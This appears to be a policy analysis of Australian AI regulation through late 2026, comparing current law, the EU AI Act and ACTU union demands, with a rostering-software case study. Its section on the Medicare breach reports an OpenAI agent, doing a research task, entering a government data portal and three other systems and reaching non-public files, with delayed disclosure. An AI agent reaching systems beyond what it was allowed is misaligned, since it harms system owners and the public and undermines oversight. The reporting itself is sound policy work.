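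The ACTU has promised "stiff penalties" without giving figures. The EU's maximum fines, listed in EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small businesses. Once the employment duties apply, a retail chain with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million for failing to tell staff about a high-risk system.

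For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is also €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose these fines, demand documents and access to a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The EU can therefore remove an unsafe model from the market, a power the ACTU wants Australia to have, but only after the model has gone on sale.

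### A retailer introduces rostering software

A supermarket chain might buy rostering software that ranks workers for each shift by their punctuality, how often they decline shifts, and their managers' ratings. Workers with low scores get fewer hours. The European Commission gives almost the same example and classes the software as high-risk, with no exemption available.

The EU column below assumes that the product first goes on sale after 2 December 2027, so the employment duties apply. The ACTU column assumes that Parliament adopts all the ACTU's demands, and that employers must reach agreements with staff rather than only consult them.

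| Step | Australian law now | EU AI Act | ACTU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain chooses the software | It need not consult staff about the purchase. | It owes staff nothing yet. | It consults staff about the potential use and reaches an agreement with them. |
| It switches the software on | It consults if this is a "major change" with significant effects. Staff can dispute a failure to consult. | It informs staff and their representatives, and appoints a trained overseer. Staff can complain to a regulator. | It keeps to the agreement. Staff can take disputes to the Fair Work Commission. |
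| It cuts a worker's shifts | It has no general duty to explain the score. The worker can contest a breach of the award or unlawful discrimination. | It tells the worker that AI was involved. The worker may be able to demand an explanation. | It explains how and why the decision was made, and by whom. The worker can seek internal and external review. |
| It dismisses a worker with a low score | It may have to justify the dismissal. An eligible worker can seek the job back or compensation. | It owes the same explanation. National employment law governs the dismissal. | It answers for the dismissal as now. The supplier may share liability. |

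Australian law gives the staff one earlier opportunity to comment. Awards must require employers to consult staff when they propose changing regular rosters or ordinary hours, before making a "definite decision". The staff can then explain how the new hours would affect their families. But the duty covers the roster, not the scoring system behind it, and it doesn't protect people whose hours are already irregular.

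The European right to an explanation is also limited. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes it as a right to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the worker considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing one Saturday shift might not qualify, but losing half of one's weekly income probably would. Even if a worker qualifies, the act does not entitle them to get the lost shifts back.

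For dismissal, Australian law already offers a stronger remedy than the EU act, because a worker can win reinstatement or compensation. Employees generally qualify after six months, or after a year in a business with fewer than 15 staff. The ACTU's proposal would change more at the stages before dismissal, where workers now have little chance to find out how the software works before it affects their pay.

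The chain could also buy a simpler program that matches staff availability to expected sales and ignores individual behaviour. That program might fall outside the EU's high-risk list, unless setting hours counts as a decision about the terms of work. It would still be high-risk under the ACTU's definition, and some workers could lose shifts because of it.

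## What the government has decided since 2024

In late 2024 Australia seemed to be heading towards a law that could have covered the retailer's rostering software. The government had just consulted on its ten guardrails and three ways to enforce them, one of which was an AI act. In November the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended an economy-wide law for high-risk AI, and the ACTU quickly backed the idea. But Senate committees can only advise, and a year later the government chose a different approach.

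### Existing laws instead of an AI act

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, under which existing laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks and each regulator would stay responsible for its own field. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for example, already oversees AI in medical software. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued in the plan that this approach is flexible and uses regulators' existing expertise. Regulators would report any gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute, and the government could then introduce targeted laws. The Productivity Commission had recommended much the same order of steps.

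The plan's chapter on safety doesn't mention the ten guardrails, but it says the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute would be key to identifying areas for greater regulation, according to The Qldr's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. The institute has $29.8 million for its first four years. It was slow to start. Its general manager had only recently been appointed when Fraser (2026) wrote about the government's AI policy in July 2026. The ACTU welcomed the institute, and by September 2026 wanted it to license AI models.

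The Australian Government (2026) formally replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the committee's final report. The government grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say which ones it accepted. But its position on an AI act was clear: existing laws would remain the foundation, and the institute "will not be a regulator".

On jobs, the reply cited Jobs and Skills Australia's 4% estimate for automation and said the agency did not expect the largest effects on employment for at least a decade. The government acknowledged that the effects were uncertain. But the agency had based its analysis on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and much more capable models were in use by April 2026. An estimate based on such an old model is a poor reason to put off rules for AI at work.

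Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister, committed to continuing three-way talks between government, business and unions on how AI affects the labour market. The commitment gave the ACTU a chance to argue for its demands but created no new rights for workers.

### The AI standards of July 2026

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI after all. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in his department would draft them.

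These standards were mostly about data centres. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised to make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. The centres would also have to cut their power use when the grid needed it, and use as little water as possible. The three also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

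The ministers said they would do all this "without undercutting conditions", but their release proposed no duties for employers that use AI. The ACTU still welcomed the Prime Minister's intervention.

The following week, six ministers listed five priorities for AI safety. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, promised to:

- legislate a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to design their products to be safe
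- consult on a second round of privacy reform
- pursue AI safety at work through a forum with business and unions
- examine consumer risks, such as shops that use surveillance to set prices
- develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

Only the first is a firm promise of a new law. The workplace priority commits the government to talks, and the framework for automated decisions would not apply to private employers.

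### The Medicare breach

The government relied on regulators that each oversee one field, and an incident in June 2026 exposed a weakness in this approach. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The *Terms of Reference* from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C) describes the agent as a non-public model doing an internet research task. The agent reached "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*.

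OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September, the Guardian reported. It sent the notice by email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that also summarises the Guardian's coverage. The agent had also entered three other systems. Albanese said there was no sign that it had obtained anyone's personal details, and called the incident "minor" in terms of privacy.

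The delay did more political damage than the files. OpenAI had been running an unreleased model, so its conduct fell outside the areas most Australian regulators monitor, and Australia had no rule specifically for reporting AI incidents. Sugue reported that Melissa Donnelly, the ACTU Secretary, told the parliamentary Joint Select Committee on AI that OpenAI "could not even be bothered to send an email to the right address". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts also revealed delays in Canberra.

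On 24 September the Prime Minister's department published the terms of reference for a rapid review. Officials would examine whether the rules on reporting, the duties of AI firms and the available penalties were adequate. Their findings would also inform the AI standards the government was already preparing.

The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations on incident reporting ask officials to consider new rules and do not themselves create a duty. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misbehaviour by AI systems as well as cyber incidents. Another is to explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, since developers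 that fear prosecution have a reason not to disclose them.

The review also asked officials to examine a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit by not taking reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by its model. Prosecutors would presumably not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would be very difficult when an agent acts on its own. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued for criminal liability because AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". However, Bot Mutiny reported, citing the Guardian, that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach.

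### Six duties for frontier AI companies

Also on 10 November, Albanese announced that the promised AI Standards legislation would include safety and security duties for frontier AI companies. The government defines these as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The companies would have to:

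- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A dedicated regulator would enforce the duties and could seek "significant penalties". The list resembles the EU's rules for the most advanced models.

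According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the new law. It probably would have, if Parliament writes the duties broadly enough. The security duty covers development, so it should apply to a model that a company has not yet released. A delay of several weeks is also hard to reconcile with "rapid" notification. But the bill's definition of an incident would have to include an agent entering a system without taking personal data. The bill would also have to specify whether the notification period starts when the agent acts or when the company finds out.

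On 10 November the government set no date for introducing the bill. Reuters, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported only that the government would introduce it in 2027. In July, Albanese and colleagues had expected the standards to become law "early next year", while Information Age had reported that the government would introduce a bill in early 2027. Until Parliament passes the bill, it imposes none of these six duties on frontier companies in Australia.

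The ACTU responded with a release in which Assistant Secretary Joseph Mitchell congratulated Albanese on "decisive action" and said the Medicare breach had shown why large AI companies could not be trusted. The ACTU also said Qantas had announced that day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs while accelerating its use of AI, and it called for workers' rights that address employers' harmful uses of AI. None of the six duties would have required Qantas to consult its staff.

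OpenAI had already accepted part of the plan in October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the joint committee and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon also described new monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model accesses the internet in a way it shouldn't. His evidence does not show that OpenAI supports the whole package, because a duty to report is easier for a developer to accept than outside evaluation or criminal liability.

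The opposition's position on the six duties is less clear, but it has helped make the case for tougher checks. Senator Jonno Duniam of the Liberal Party co-chairs the joint committee, which wrote to Albanese in October with early advice. The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Both ideas are more intrusive than a general duty to allow evaluation. Duniam's own comments to reporters were about copyright. He said Australian rights holders should control how others use their material and receive compensation.

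The committee's final report followed in late November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the report backed frontier AI training in Australia, but with conditions on the companies that do it. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several technology executives called the recommendations a solid start, provided the government acts on them.

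It is harder to tell where the main employers' groups stand on the November plan. They have less reason to oppose it than the ACTU's act, because most of their members use AI rather than develop frontier models. A bank or a mining company would have no new paperwork under the six duties, and unions would gain no new say over what it buys. The Tech Council, whose members include Microsoft and Google, has more at stake, and in 2024 it objected to a new regulator.

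### What the unions would get

The table compares the ACTU's main demands with the government's position in early December 2026. "Met" means only that the government has promised it.

| ACTU demand | Government's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on AI developers, with a regulator and penalties | Promised for frontier companies | Met for those companies |
| Reports of major incidents | Promised for frontier companies | Met for those companies |
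| Regular safety audits | Frontier companies must allow independent evaluation | Largely met |
| Rules in place before companies train frontier models in Australia | The standards will cover AI training, but the bill has no firm date | Partly met |
| Consent and payment for training data | Promised artists control over their work; ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining | Partly met |
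| A licence to sell a model, and bans on unsafe ones | Not among the six duties | Absent |
| Duties for all high-risk AI, including AI at work | Relies on existing laws | Absent |
| Consultation before the final decision; AI Implementation Agreements | Talks with business and unions | Absent |
| Explanation and review of decisions about workers | Some disclosure under privacy law | Mostly absent |
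| Protection from AI-driven stress and work intensification | A review has recommended a national strategy | Undecided |

The government has moved furthest on the ACTU's newest demands. In September 2026, Donnelly called for audits, incident reports and penalties for AI developers, and Albanese promised versions of all three less than two months later. The Medicare breach became public in between, so the unions should not get most of the credit. The government has made no commitment to the demand for earlier consultation, which goes back to 1984.

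Independent evaluation is also weaker than a licence, which a company would need before it could sell a model. Under the six duties as announced, an evaluator could find a serious flaw in a model that is already on sale. The regulator could then seek a penalty. The government has not said whether the regulator could also order the company to withdraw the model, though the bill might add that power.

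The most important difference for workers is that the six duties fall on the developers of frontier models rather than on employers. If the retailer's rostering software runs on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage its "serious risks". But the developer does not choose the retailer's scoring criteria or cut anyone's shifts. Most of the ACTU's workplace demands concern employers' choices, which the duties do not cover.

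The November plan is therefore compatible with the December 2025 approach. The government found that existing regulators did not cover the conduct of frontier developers, and promised a law that would. It has not accepted the Senate committee's case for a law covering high-risk AI across the economy, and it still leaves AI at work to workplace, safety and privacy law.

### Changes to workplace law

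The government has sent most of the unions' workplace demands to the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, which Rishworth leads. AI safety at work is one of the forum's five agreed priorities. Business, unions and government all take part, so any proposal should have wide support. But employers' groups have resisted earlier consultation for decades, and an agreed approach is likely to leave out whatever they oppose most. The forum also cannot change the Fair Work Act, because that would take a bill.

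Work safety law may change sooner. On 19 October 2026, a review of Australia's model work health and safety laws called for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies. According to the ACTU, the strategy would address surveillance, the way software allocates work, work intensity and workers' loss of control over their jobs. The review also recommended stronger rights to representation and consultation on safety. These changes could help the retailer's staff if the rostering system caused exhausting shifts, because exhaustion would be a safety risk even if the software was not a "major change" under the Fair Work Act. They would help less if a worker only lost hours.

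However, a strategy does not create legal duties. The recommendations go to federal, state and territory ministers. The model laws are a template, so each parliament has to enact any changes itself, and workers in one state could gain protections years before workers in another.

In its April reply to the Senate committee, the government also pointed to an inquiry into the National Employment Standards, the minimum conditions in the Fair Work Act, such as leave and maximum weekly hours. A House of Representatives committee took up the inquiry in November 2025 and will consider whether the standards suit the changing nature of work. The standards do not currently include a duty to consult on new technology. The inquiry could recommend adding one, but its terms, as the government describes them, do not mention AI. A separate review is examining recent laws that protect gig workers and others.

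The one change with a set date takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must then say in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they largely automate, and what personal information they use. A rejected job applicant could learn from the policy that an employer uses software to screen candidates, but not why the software rejected them, and they would gain no right to a review. The rule will help existing staff less, because the Privacy Act largely exempts private employers' records about their own employees. In 2024 the ACTU demanded an end to that exemption, and the second round of privacy reform would be an obvious place to remove it.
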